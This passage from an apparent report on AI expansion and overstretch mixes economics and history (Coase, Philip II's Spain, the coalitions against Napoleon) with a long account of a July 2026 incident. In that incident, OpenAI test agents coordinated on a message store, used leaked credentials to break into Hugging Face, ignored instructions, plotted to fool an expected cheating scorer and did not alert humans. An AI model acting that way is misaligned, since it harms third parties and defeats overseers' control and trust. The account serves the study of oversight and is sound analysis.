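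The result varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty on the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but on a task about recommending news articles it stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One of them, GPT-5-mini, was worse in teams because it couldn't reliably send emails in the right format. Later models may coordinate much better than any of these.

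Hanson was therefore right that shared values don't guarantee coordinated action. Agents with identical weights behaved differently because they had different roles, so testing a saved state alone wouldn't show how an army of its copies would behave. But the teams were more effective at the client's goal, and they lost scruples that had got in its way. If a government told such a team to plan an annexation, the team might pursue the task more single-mindedly than any of its members would alone.

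### Contracts instead of loyalty

Hanson thought property, contracts and trade would supply most of the gains that Shulman expected from loyalty. Farmers have long worked under the threat of starvation without belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to die when it could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a lineage would cost little more.

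AI may make this alternative easier. According to Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues in *The Coasean Singularity?*, AI agents could do much of the work of trading in markets, such as comparing prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. Hanson's argument seems stronger for ordinary business. But contracts need someone to enforce them, and Shulman was also interested in piracy, politics and war, where courts are weak or absent. States have usually fought under those conditions, so loyalty may matter more for conquest than for commerce.

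### Patel's automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* applies many of Shulman's ideas to AI models instead of emulations, and leaves out self-sacrifice. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could set the strategy for every product, review every change to the code and answer every customer. None would advance its own career at the company's expense, so the principal-agent problem inside the firm would disappear.

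A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. If this worked, it would answer Hanson's objection about lost learning. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again," but agents in the experiments ignored each other's emails. He is describing much more capable AI, so the experiments don't refute him, but they suggest that using identical copies won't be enough to ensure coordination.

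Patel also says that the principal-agent problem at the top of a company would grow worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company and its shareholders would know roughly nothing. A human board can sometimes learn of a chief executive's misconduct from a disgruntled deputy. If every deputy is a copy of the chief executive, the board loses that source.

### How large would such a firm grow?

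Patel uses the work of the economist Ronald Coase to explain how large these firms might become. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist when people could buy every service on the open market. He answered that using the market has costs, because buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within limits.

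Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, managing each extra transaction becomes harder and managers make more mistakes. The firm stops growing when handling one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or another firm.

A simple version shows what AI might change. Suppose the nth transaction costs a firm a + bn to handle internally and costs m on the market. The firm then grows to

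n = (m − a)/b.

With the invented figures m = $10, a = $2 and b = $0.008, the firm handles 1,000 transactions. If AI halves both internal costs (a and b), the firm grows to 2,250. If AI halves only the cost of using the market (m), the firm shrinks to 375. If AI halves all three, the firm stays at 1,000.

Patel expects internal costs to fall furthest, since copies can exchange information so easily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the local knowledge they needed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can record much of this knowledge and process far more of it than a human head office could. In their model, once local knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is better whenever

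λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a local manager's effort, and α is the share of the return that the manager could get without headquarters. If managers could get 20% of the return without headquarters, central ownership would win whenever joint direction raised the return by more than 60%. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

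Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, answers that knowledge can also move from the centre to individuals. A café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, and a café owner who could get the same expertise from AI might leave the chain. Individuals could gain abilities that only large organisations used to have, particularly if many people had access to good models.

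Patel's case for larger firms is plausible but incomplete, because Patel discusses falling costs inside firms much more than falling costs between them. Copies of one model may lower both. Two companies that run the same model might deal with each other almost as easily as two departments do, which would give them less reason to merge. The same reasoning could apply to states. Easier administration would let an empire govern more provinces, but easier trade would reduce what it gained by owning them.

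### Feedback from outside

Even Patel doesn't expect one firm to take over the whole economy. He follows Gwern, who describes two levels of learning. Plans inside a company can improve quickly, but they rest on the company's own measures of success, which may be wrong. Profit and loss, and eventually bankruptcy, provide a slower test that the company can't redefine. A firm that absorbed all its competitors and suppliers would lose much of this test. It could no longer compare its costs with anyone else's, and copies of a single mind would probably share a mistaken view of how well they were doing.

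Patel suggests that a very large firm might run its own internal competition by giving more computing power to departments that perform well, though it would still have to decide what counts as performing well. He also thinks better AI could shift the balance towards much larger firms. This seems right where results are quick and easy to measure, as in parcel delivery. It is less convincing for decisions such as whether to enter a war, where a leader may see only one result in a lifetime.

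The market test also restrains expansion. A company that opened branches just to get bigger would lose money on them, and its shareholders or lenders would eventually stop funding it. An autonomous AI group with its own chips and power supply would have no lenders, so it could keep growing after growth stopped being useful, until it ran short of resources or a rival took advantage of the waste.

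## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: AI agents acting as a group

Shulman and Patel imagined large groups of copies acting together. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents acted together for several days, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It didn't realise what they were doing until a week after the attack.

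OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use and could redact what they wrote. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

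### From a note to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and submit a secret code as proof. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible.

The agents began leaving messages before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking for a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 4 July, the agents were using the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and on 7 July began new tests with tens of thousands of agents.

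- On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- On 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget took over from the first and began assigning work to others.
- On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them.
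- Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there.
- Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, and the attack faded.
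- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### Roles and rules

No human gave the agents these roles. The agent that took over on 9 July sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Other agents became recruiters or specialised in one part of the attack.

The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for a file and allowing others to veto a change. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy, but only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan and then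 went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed the reluctant ones. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that the result would help hundreds, and the reluctant agent appears to have given in.

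This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected from copies, but the volunteers often gave up little, since many thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the secret code too early. An agent that still hoped to pass removed its experiment minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have spoiled its result.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

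In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in credentials or shared machines, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several of these interests. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score. The listed reasons did not include running more copies of themselves or holding Hugging Face's servers as an end in itself. The agent that had assigned much of the work hoped the servers might be connected to its own task, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. This is weak evidence because its transcript ends soon afterwards, but an agent with expansionist values would have had a reason to stay interested.

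Trying to pass a test was enough to make the agents behave in an expansionist way. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

### Which copies took part

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Instances of the same model share weights, but not all of them joined. OpenAI withheld the exact size of the tests, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board.

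An agent's circumstances strongly affected whether it took part. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. An agent with a solvable task could finish it without looking for help. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to take part.

Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it, so at most 53 did not. About 500 of the board's users never attacked, which means most of them must have come from outside this group. Some may have finished too early or arrived too late to take part.

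Clear refusals were rare. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to keep out of it. Another went on attacking but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

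None of the agents tried to warn a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no easy way to do it. A human conspiracy of this size would have been much more likely to include an informer. Like the copied commanders in the last section, these agents were likely to make the same choice, so if one was unlikely to inform, the others probably were too.

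### Delegates acting against their sponsor

OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, but they did not follow this instruction. The usual principal-agent problem in a large empire is that each distant official serves himself, whereas these agents mostly served one another.

Japan's government had a similar experience in 1931 with the Kwantung Army, its garrison in southern Manchuria. On 18 September, some of the army's officers blew up a short stretch of Japanese-owned railway, blamed Chinese troops, and used the explosion as a pretext for conquest. The cabinet in Tokyo wanted to contain the fighting, but the army kept advancing and held Manchuria's main cities by February.

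| | Kwantung Army, 1931 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A few plotters and about 10,000 soldiers | About 700 attackers |
| Time to organise | About two years | Under three days |
| Means of discipline | Military rank and punishment | Assignments, vetoes and persuasion |
| Sponsor's response | Called for restraint, then accepted the conquest | Stopped the agents once it understood what had happened |

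The Japanese plotters needed to win over their commander, but not 10,000 soldiers, because soldiers followed orders. The agents had no ranks, so each had to decide whether to join, yet they organised far faster. Their similar training probably helped. They often understood one another's terse messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

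A warning about the agents took weeks to have any effect inside OpenAI, while an agent's discovery could reach hundreds of other agents within hours. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the importance of the messages.

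### A mistake they all made

The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a model would check their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed just by submitting the code it had worked out on the first night. Instead, the group spent days on elaborate ways to disguise its cheating and attacked another company for clues.

Human groups make shared mistakes too, and these agents could correct some of theirs. When one predicted a wave of computer restarts on very little evidence, others soon showed that it was wrong. But an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so one that submitted the code and passed couldn't tell the rest. As in Gwern's point about firms that lose the test of the market, more copies do little to correct a mistake if none of them can see the result.

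If a conqueror relied on copies to run its military commands, they might all misjudge an enemy in the same way at once. A rival could also plant a false belief in all of them by putting it in a document they were likely to read.

### Stopping every copy

The sudden stop on 12 July showed that such a group can collapse quickly, without any agent defeating the coordinators or persuading them to give up. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the coordinators' runs. If they are right, that process ended the most active phase of the attack before anyone at OpenAI had recognised that an attack was under way.

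OpenAI's deliberate shutdown came later. An alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the attack and stopped the ExploitGym tests. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. Tokyo couldn't switch off the Kwantung Army's soldiers, and it had to worry about a coup at home if it tried to discipline their officers.

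On 29 July, OpenAI found that the shutdown had missed another version of the model, and stopped that too. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. To stop a group of copies, an owner therefore has to find every version of the model and remove anything its instances have left behind that other agents could use.

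The power to stop every copy was also of little use until someone saw a reason to use it, and 69 days passed between the first note on 12 May and the shutdown on 20 July. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this claim already knowing how the attack unfolded, and future agents may behave differently.

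### Selection during training

The attack involved little selection because it lasted only a few days and the agents didn't produce new models that could inherit their habits. The test was also unusual, with impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and the normal safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. We therefore can't tell from this incident how often agents in ordinary use would form such a group.

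The model's training is more informative about selection. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which makes the behaviour behind them more common. OpenAI found that some agents had succeeded by breaking into parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use, and training rewarded them for it. These intrusions became more frequent in one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

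Japan's army made a similar mistake when it later promoted the officers who had planned the seizure of Manchuria. In both cases, the sponsor rewarded its delegates' success without punishing their methods. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators have shown that the training gave the agents a goal of expanding, but it did strengthen habits that would be useful for pursuing one.

Selection turned against these habits only after the attack, when the research model and the models derived from it lost all their computing power. This resembles Boudry's example of dogs, in which an owner stops breeding from an animal that has bitten someone. During training, OpenAI had been selecting for the same habits, because they helped agents complete their tasks and nobody had noticed how the agents were doing it.

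## Philip II's Spain: overstretch and rule at a distance

Orders from Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, took about two weeks to reach an army in the Netherlands, whereas OpenAI could have stopped its agents within minutes if it had understood what they were doing. Philip also ruled Milan, Naples, Sicily and an American empire that stretched from Buenos Aires to Lower California. He gained the Philippines in 1571 and Portugal in 1580, and he was at war for almost his whole reign. His empire is a standard example of overstretch, but historians disagree about whether it could afford its wars.

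### Letters, soldiers and silver

A governor in Brussels who sent Philip a question waited about a month for the answer. Spain and its allies defeated the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto, off Greece, on 7 October 1571, and the news reached Philip on 31 October. An exchange of letters with Manila could take two years or more, because ships had to cross both the Atlantic and the Pacific in the right seasons.

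Philip added to the delay by trying to do everything himself. The Herald quotes a complaint from 1584 that he had "no time left to resolve what matters most". In 1566, Protestant crowds attacked some 400 churches in the Netherlands. Philip came down with a fever when the news arrived, and according to HistoryNet, important state business stopped for a fortnight.

Soldiers moved more slowly than letters. French, English and Dutch ships often controlled the sea route, so many of Philip's troops marched from northern Italy to the Netherlands, which took about seven weeks. Much of the money to pay them came from American silver, and the yearly shipments varied widely.

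### The Army of Flanders

Castile, the largest of Spain's kingdoms, paid for most of these wars. *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010) reconstructs Castile's accounts for 1566–1596, partly from every clause of 416 loan contracts. In those years the Army of Flanders, which fought the revolt in the Netherlands, cost 77.3 million ducats, more than half of Castile's military spending and about 32% of its revenue.

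The historian Paul Kennedy explains in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that armies had become so large because towns had built new fortifications with bastions, and besieging such a town or holding it afterwards required many infantry. In 1574 the Army of Flanders numbered 86,000 men.

The treasury could never pay that many soldiers at once. Kattenberg (2016), in *Military Rebellion and Reason of State*, counts at least 45 mutinies in the army between 1572 and 1607, over harsh conditions and unreliable pay. One of the largest began around Christmas 1599, the year after Philip's death, when cold and hungry soldiers left their camp and elected a leader. Their commanders didn't dare attack them, in case other troops joined the mutiny. They let the mutineers occupy the small town of Diest, whose inhabitants had to put up with about 6,000 soldiers and followers for eleven months.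 The mutineers took no orders, but they promised to defend the town against the Dutch, and many of them fought for Spain at the battle of Nieuwpoort after a general begged them to come. Settling the mutiny cost about 546,000 escudos, or 16% of what Madrid sent the army in an average year.

Historians often describe such mutinies as strikes. The soldiers of Diest had broken their oath, but they only wanted their wages and had no wish to overthrow the king or join his enemies.

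### Four suspended payments

Philip sold long-term bonds backed by particular taxes and never defaulted on them. He also took short-term loans from bankers, who could deliver money almost anywhere in his European territories but typically earned 14% on a loan. He stopped payments on these loans in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596.

In the years before 1575, Philip fought both the Ottomans and the Dutch while silver shipments fell. He asked the Cortes, an assembly of Castile's main cities, to triple the sales tax, but it delayed. In September 1575 he stopped paying short-term debts of 14.6 million ducats, about two years' revenue. The next year, his troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which had stayed loyal to him. The provinces of the Netherlands then united against the mutineers and drove Spanish forces out of much of the country.

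Philip's bankers eventually got back 62% of what he owed them, on average, and started lending to him again. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, argue that his Genoese lenders had some power over him because they acted as a group and could jointly refuse him new credit when he defaulted.

### Could Spain afford its empire?

Kennedy argues, in CRC Press's summary, that powers take on military commitments while they are rising and can't sustain them once they lose their economic lead. He says Spain failed because war was getting much more expensive, the country had too many enemies on too many fronts, and its government raised money in ways that damaged the economy. Other states had years of peace in which to recover, but Spain usually went straight from one war to the next.

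Drelichman and Voth accept that the wars were expensive but deny that they made Philip insolvent. Kennedy puts his debts at his death at 100 million ducats, with interest taking two-thirds of revenue. Their figures are 66 million ducats and about half of revenue. They also calculate his primary surplus, which is the revenue left after all spending except debt payments. It averaged 31.5% of revenue. The debt that such a surplus can support, as a multiple of yearly revenue, is

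D* = PS / (r − g),

where PS is the surplus as a share of revenue, r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of revenue. With r at 9.4% and g at 3.37%, Philip could support debts of 5.2 times his revenue. His actual debts averaged 5.5 times. On this view he defaulted because he was short of cash at particular moments, as a solvent company may be when its customers pay late.

This is good evidence that Philip was not hopelessly bankrupt, but it depends heavily on 1575–1584, a decade with less fighting, when he could have supported much more debt than he had. In the decades before and after, he could support debts of only about 3.7 times his revenue but owed nearly six times his revenue. The result also depends on revenue continuing to grow, and revenue grew partly because of higher taxes and record silver shipments. If it had grown at 1.5% a year, roughly Britain's rate in the eighteenth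 century, he could have supported debts of only 4.0 times his revenue. In an earlier draft of *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, Voth and Drelichman claimed only that the debts were sustainable for most of the reign.

The two accounts also cover different periods. Kennedy follows Spain to 1659, by which time silver receipts had dwindled and Catalonia and Portugal had revolted. Philip could probably pay for his wars as long as his revenue kept growing, but his grandson Philip IV could not. Both accounts treat war as the main burden. Drelichman and Voth estimate that if Spain had won in the Netherlands after 1588, Philip's debts would have ended at 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. Most of the gain would have come from a smaller army there, and very little from taxing the Dutch.

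Spain's overstretch had several possible causes: distance, the cost of garrisons and administration, a shortage of money, and delegates who pursued their own interests. AI would affect some of these much more than others.

### Power and distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a loss-of-strength gradient, by which a power gets weaker the farther from home it has to fight. In his simplest version, a power with strength a at home has strength a − cx at a distance of x miles, where c is the strength it loses per mile. It can then defeat a rival with home strength b, at a distance of s miles, only if

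a − cs > b.

Suppose a great power has a strength of 100 and a small one, 1,000 miles away, has 40. If the great power loses 0.08 per mile, it arrives with a strength of 20 and can't conquer the small one. If better transport and communications halve the loss, it arrives with 60 and can conquer it. Power also fell with distance in Turchin's simulation, but exponentially instead of in a straight line.

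The gradient combines delays in moving information with delays in moving things. Philip's letters took two weeks to reach Brussels, and his soldiers took seven. An AI system's messages would take about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world through optical fibre, so a copy in Manila could consult one in Madrid several times a second. In a conflict fought only by hacking, c would be close to zero, because an attack over the network is about as strong from 10,000 miles away as from nearby.

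Spare transformers, replacement chips and guards still have to travel by ship and truck. An AI system could therefore take control of a distant data centre much more easily than it could keep it, since the owner can send people to the building. Fast communication depends on cables and satellites that an enemy can attack. A distant copy of the system that lost contact would have to act on its own, as Philip's governors did between letters.

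### Power, repairs and guards

An AI instance doesn't need food or a pension, but the machines it runs on cost money to operate even when no one is attacking them. The 72,000-chip example site from earlier in the report would draw about 150 megawatts, which would cost about $92 million a year at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. If 5% of the chips failed each year, someone would have to replace about ten a day.

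Until robots can maintain its hardware, an AI group will depend on people who expect to be paid. Even if its instances were perfectly loyal, it could face a strike like the one at Diest, because its technicians could refuse to replace broken chips. Good robots would remove this weakness, though they would also need power, parts and repair.

Scattered sites are also harder to defend. If a group divides 40 guards equally among four sites, an attacker with 11 equally capable fighters can outnumber the guards at any one site. Spain had this problem on its many fronts, where it had to keep troops in places that enemies might never attack. If the guards are software and the attack comes over a network, all 40 instances can defend the same site within seconds and then move to another. They would be stretched only if several sites were attacked at once.

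AI could make administration much cheaper. Philip knew very little about his own finances. Tax collectors and city councils often agreed to pay him a fixed sum and kept anything above it, so much of the extra revenue in a good year went to them. Honest AI officials could report what each town owed and pass on the full amount. They might also let an empire do without many of the clerks and inspectors who check on other officials.

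But better administration wouldn't make people willing to pay. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* describes how taxpayers in Sicily and Naples supported a fleet to defend them against the Turks but resented paying for a war in the Netherlands. Catalonia revolted in 1640 when Philip IV tried to make it pay for the troops defending Spain's frontier. A town whose electricity goes to a distant AI system's wars might object in the same way, even if it were billed accurately. The AI group would avoid this problem only if it didn't need the people living near its machines.

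### Credit and growth

Philip's money problems would look very different in a fast-growing economy. If revenue grows faster than the interest rate, debts shrink relative to revenue even without a surplus. Suppose an AI group owes five times its yearly revenue at 10% interest and pays back neither interest nor principal. If its revenue grows by 20%, the debt falls to about 4.6 times revenue after a year. If growth then slows to 3%, the group needs a surplus of about a third of its revenue to stop the debt from rising relative to revenue. Philip achieved a surplus of roughly that size, but few modern borrowers could do so easily.

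Fast growth could therefore pay for much expansion, then leave the expansionist badly exposed when the growth ended. Lenders might foresee this and charge higher interest, which would make the expansionist reach the limit sooner.

A sudden shortage of cash might also stop an AI group faster than it stopped Philip. His soldiers served for months or years on promises and plunder, whereas an instance stops working as soon as the electricity company cuts it off. The damage would be easier to repair, because instances without power can't sack a city as Philip's unpaid soldiers did, and the group could restart them once it had paid the bill. Power companies, cloud providers and chip makers could jointly refuse to supply a group that was attacking others, as the Genoese bankers jointly refused to lend to Philip. This would not work against a group that owned its own power stations and could make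 its own parts.

### Sending a copy instead of a general

Millidge thinks that disloyal delegates and poor coordination were the main reasons no ancient empire took over the world. Captured land yields resources for more troops, who can capture more land, but a pharaoh couldn't lead every campaign himself. He had to appoint a general, who might seize the throne, and then officials to govern the conquered land, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy with exactly the same mind and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge expects that this could allow much larger groups to form, and he compares the change to the evolution of animals from single cells.

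Rome illustrates his argument better than Philip's Spain does. Roman generals repeatedly marched on the capital with their own armies, while none of Philip's governors in the Netherlands set himself up as a rival king. Philip's soldiers were disloyal mainly when he failed to pay them. If he could have replaced every commander with a copy of himself, the Army of Flanders would still have cost about as much, and the Dutch would still have had their fortifications. He might even have fared worse, since the copies would presumably have shared his habit of trying to settle every detail personally.

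However, the problem of delegation probably harmed Philip more than the record of rebellions suggests. So many decisions had to wait for him partly because he was afraid to trust others. A ruler who trusted his delegates completely could let them act at once and give the best of them much larger armies. Copies would have helped even if the old generals had been perfectly loyal, because Philip could not be sure they were.

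A copy's loyalty also depends on what it reads and does after it leaves. Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for parts of a large mind that start to reproduce for their own benefit, and thinks a group of AIs would need defences against it. OpenAI's agents ignored their owner's rules to help one another, though they were not trying to replace their owner.

### Coordination among many copies

Even loyal copies have to find out what the others are doing. On the first night of the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in three hours, or about 22 each. Assuming an average of 100 tokens per message, an agent could have read all of them in about 119,000 tokens. If 700 agents had posted at the same rate, they would have produced nearly 15,700 messages and 1.6 million tokens, about 12 times as much as the longest request considered in the section on copying.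 Each agent would have had to ignore most of the messages or rely on another agent to choose which ones it read.

A hierarchy makes the reading manageable. Suppose a million instances each write a 1,000-token report, and each manager condenses 100 reports into one of the same length. With 10,000 managers in a lower layer and 100 in an upper one, the central instance would read 100 reports totalling 100,000 tokens, or one in 10,000 of the original billion. Philip's councils summarised his letters for the same reason, and with the same risk that a summary could leave out a crucial fact.

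An AI group could run a thousand central instances, but each would then know different things, and they would have to settle their disagreements. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the agents that ignored a teammate's warnings were in small teams. Better models may read reports more carefully, but they will still have to choose which ones to read, because tokens used on a teammate's report can't be used on their own work. The size at which the burden of communication outweighs the benefit of another member depends on the task. Copies that answer separate customers hardly need to communicate, while copies planning one military campaign need to do so constantly.

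### Beyond Earth

The speed of light limits how fast a message can travel, but this hardly matters on Earth, where a question and answer can travel between opposite sides of the planet in about 0.2 seconds. A mind would have to work 12 million times faster than Philip's court for that delay to feel as long as his four-week exchange with Brussels.

Mars can be 20 light-minutes from Earth, so a question and its answer would take 40 minutes. To a mind 1,000 times faster than Philip's court, Mars would be as remote as Brussels was to Philip. At 35 tokens per second, a single instance on Mars would write 84,000 tokens while it waited, almost as many as in the sessions in which researchers tested agents for goal drift. Faster AI can do more before a reply arrives, so a group that gains speed to beat its rivals becomes harder to hold together across a given distance.

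Alpha Centauri is about 4.4 light-years away, so a colony there would wait nearly nine years for an answer to a question. If it trained a new model every three to six months, 17 to 35 generations of models would pass in that time. Millidge argues that the size of a realm with one set of values would then depend on how well an AI could make its distant successors keep its aims. Beyond some distance, the AI might decide against founding colonies because they would come to have different aims.

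The colony could keep its original weights, but it would risk falling behind any neighbour that kept improving. An AI that wanted more exact copies of itself might therefore stay close to home, while one that cared only that something kept spreading could send out colonies without worrying about what they became.

### Giving up a province

On Earth, slow messages and disloyal officials would limit large powers much less with AI. But each site a group held would still add costs for electricity, repair, supply and physical defence, and debts would still become dangerous when growth slowed. An expansionist could therefore govern more than Philip did, but its conquests would still have to be worth the cost of keeping.

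Spain often failed to apply this test. Between 1566 and 1654 it sent at least 218 million ducats to the Netherlands, while the crown received 121 million from the Americas. The Cortes suggested leaving the Dutch to divine punishment. Spain's leaders refused, partly to protect their reputation and partly because they feared each loss would lead to another. In 1635, one argument in Madrid was that a serious defeat in Germany, Lombardy or the Netherlands would bring down the rest of the empire.

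An AI group could retreat more easily than Spain could. It could copy its files elsewhere before leaving, so it would lose machines but none of its members or their knowledge. Its reputation might still suffer if rivals concluded that it would give up other sites under pressure. But a group that had expanded only for revenue could immediately abandon any site that stopped making money.

A group that valued a site for its own sake would find it harder to leave. Suppose the site earns $80 million a year and costs $100 million to run and defend. A group that wants only money will leave. A group that values holding the site as much as another $30 million a year will stay, and will have $20 million less each year to spend on everything else. Overstretch would therefore still select against groups that value expansion for its own sake, and more strongly than against groups that expand as a means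 to something else.

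## The coalitions against Napoleon: balancing and speed

Philip II's rivals could also make his conquests too expensive to keep if they acted together. France, England and the Dutch allied against him in 1596, but France made a separate peace two years later. Coalitions often broke up this way. France, usually under Napoleon's command, defeated five coalitions between 1792 and 1809 before a sixth took Paris in 1814.

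### Why the early coalitions broke up

Stopping a conqueror benefits every state that he might attack next, including those that stay out of the war. Suppose each of five states would gain 100 from stopping him, but would lose 40 by joining the coalition, and each member adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Joining raises a state's own expected gain by only 20, which is less than the 40 it loses, so it does better to stay out, whatever the others do. But if all five join, each ends up 60 better off than if none had.

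Prussia tried to get this benefit without fighting. It left the First Coalition in 1795, partly to concentrate on its share of Poland, and it stayed neutral when Britain, Austria and Russia fought Napoleon in 1805. Napoleon encouraged this neutrality by offering Prussia Hanover, which belonged to the British king. When Prussia finally went to war in 1806, Austria stayed out. The French destroyed the main Prussian armies in October, before Russian help could arrive.

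Coalition members that did fight often left early. Austria made a separate peace in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, and Russia did so in 1807. Each departure left the remaining allies weaker, so a state that expected its partners to leave had a reason to leave first.

The coalitions were also slow. Napoleon's army left the Channel coast in late August 1805 and surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm, in southern Germany, while the Russian troops the Austrians were waiting for were still far to the east. The Austrians surrendered on 20 October. In 1809, Britain's main expedition to help Austria landed on the Dutch coast more than three weeks after Napoleon won the decisive battle at Wagram, near Vienna.

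### Why the coalition of 1813–14 held

Napoleon took about 600,000 men into Russia in 1812 and lost most of them. Even then, the coalition took months to assemble. Prussia, which had sent troops to fight for him in Russia, changed sides in early 1813, and Austria joined only in August. The coalition had this much time because Napoleon could not quickly replace his experienced soldiers and horses.

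The allies had learned from their defeats, so they agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his marshals instead until they could combine their armies. At Leipzig in October, more than 300,000 allied soldiers defeated about 200,000 of Napoleon's.

Leaving the coalition had also become less attractive. Prussia had lost about half its territory after its defeat, and Austria's treaties with France had never brought lasting security. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and make no separate peace. Britain also promised its allies £5 million for that year, to cover part of the war costs that had tempted them to stay out. The alliance had nearly failed the month before, when Napoleon won several battles in a week and the Austrian commander asked for an armistice.

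A coalition that already exists can act much sooner. Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815. The allied powers were still negotiating in Vienna, and they renewed their alliance on 25 March. Their soldiers took longer, and the main Austrian and Russian armies had not yet reached the fighting when Napoleon lost at Waterloo in June.

### How often balancing has worked

Balance-of-power theory holds that states will join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them all, so such domination should be rare. Scholars developed the theory mainly from modern European history, so that history is a poor test of it. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies from outside modern Europe, which together cover more than 2,000 years.

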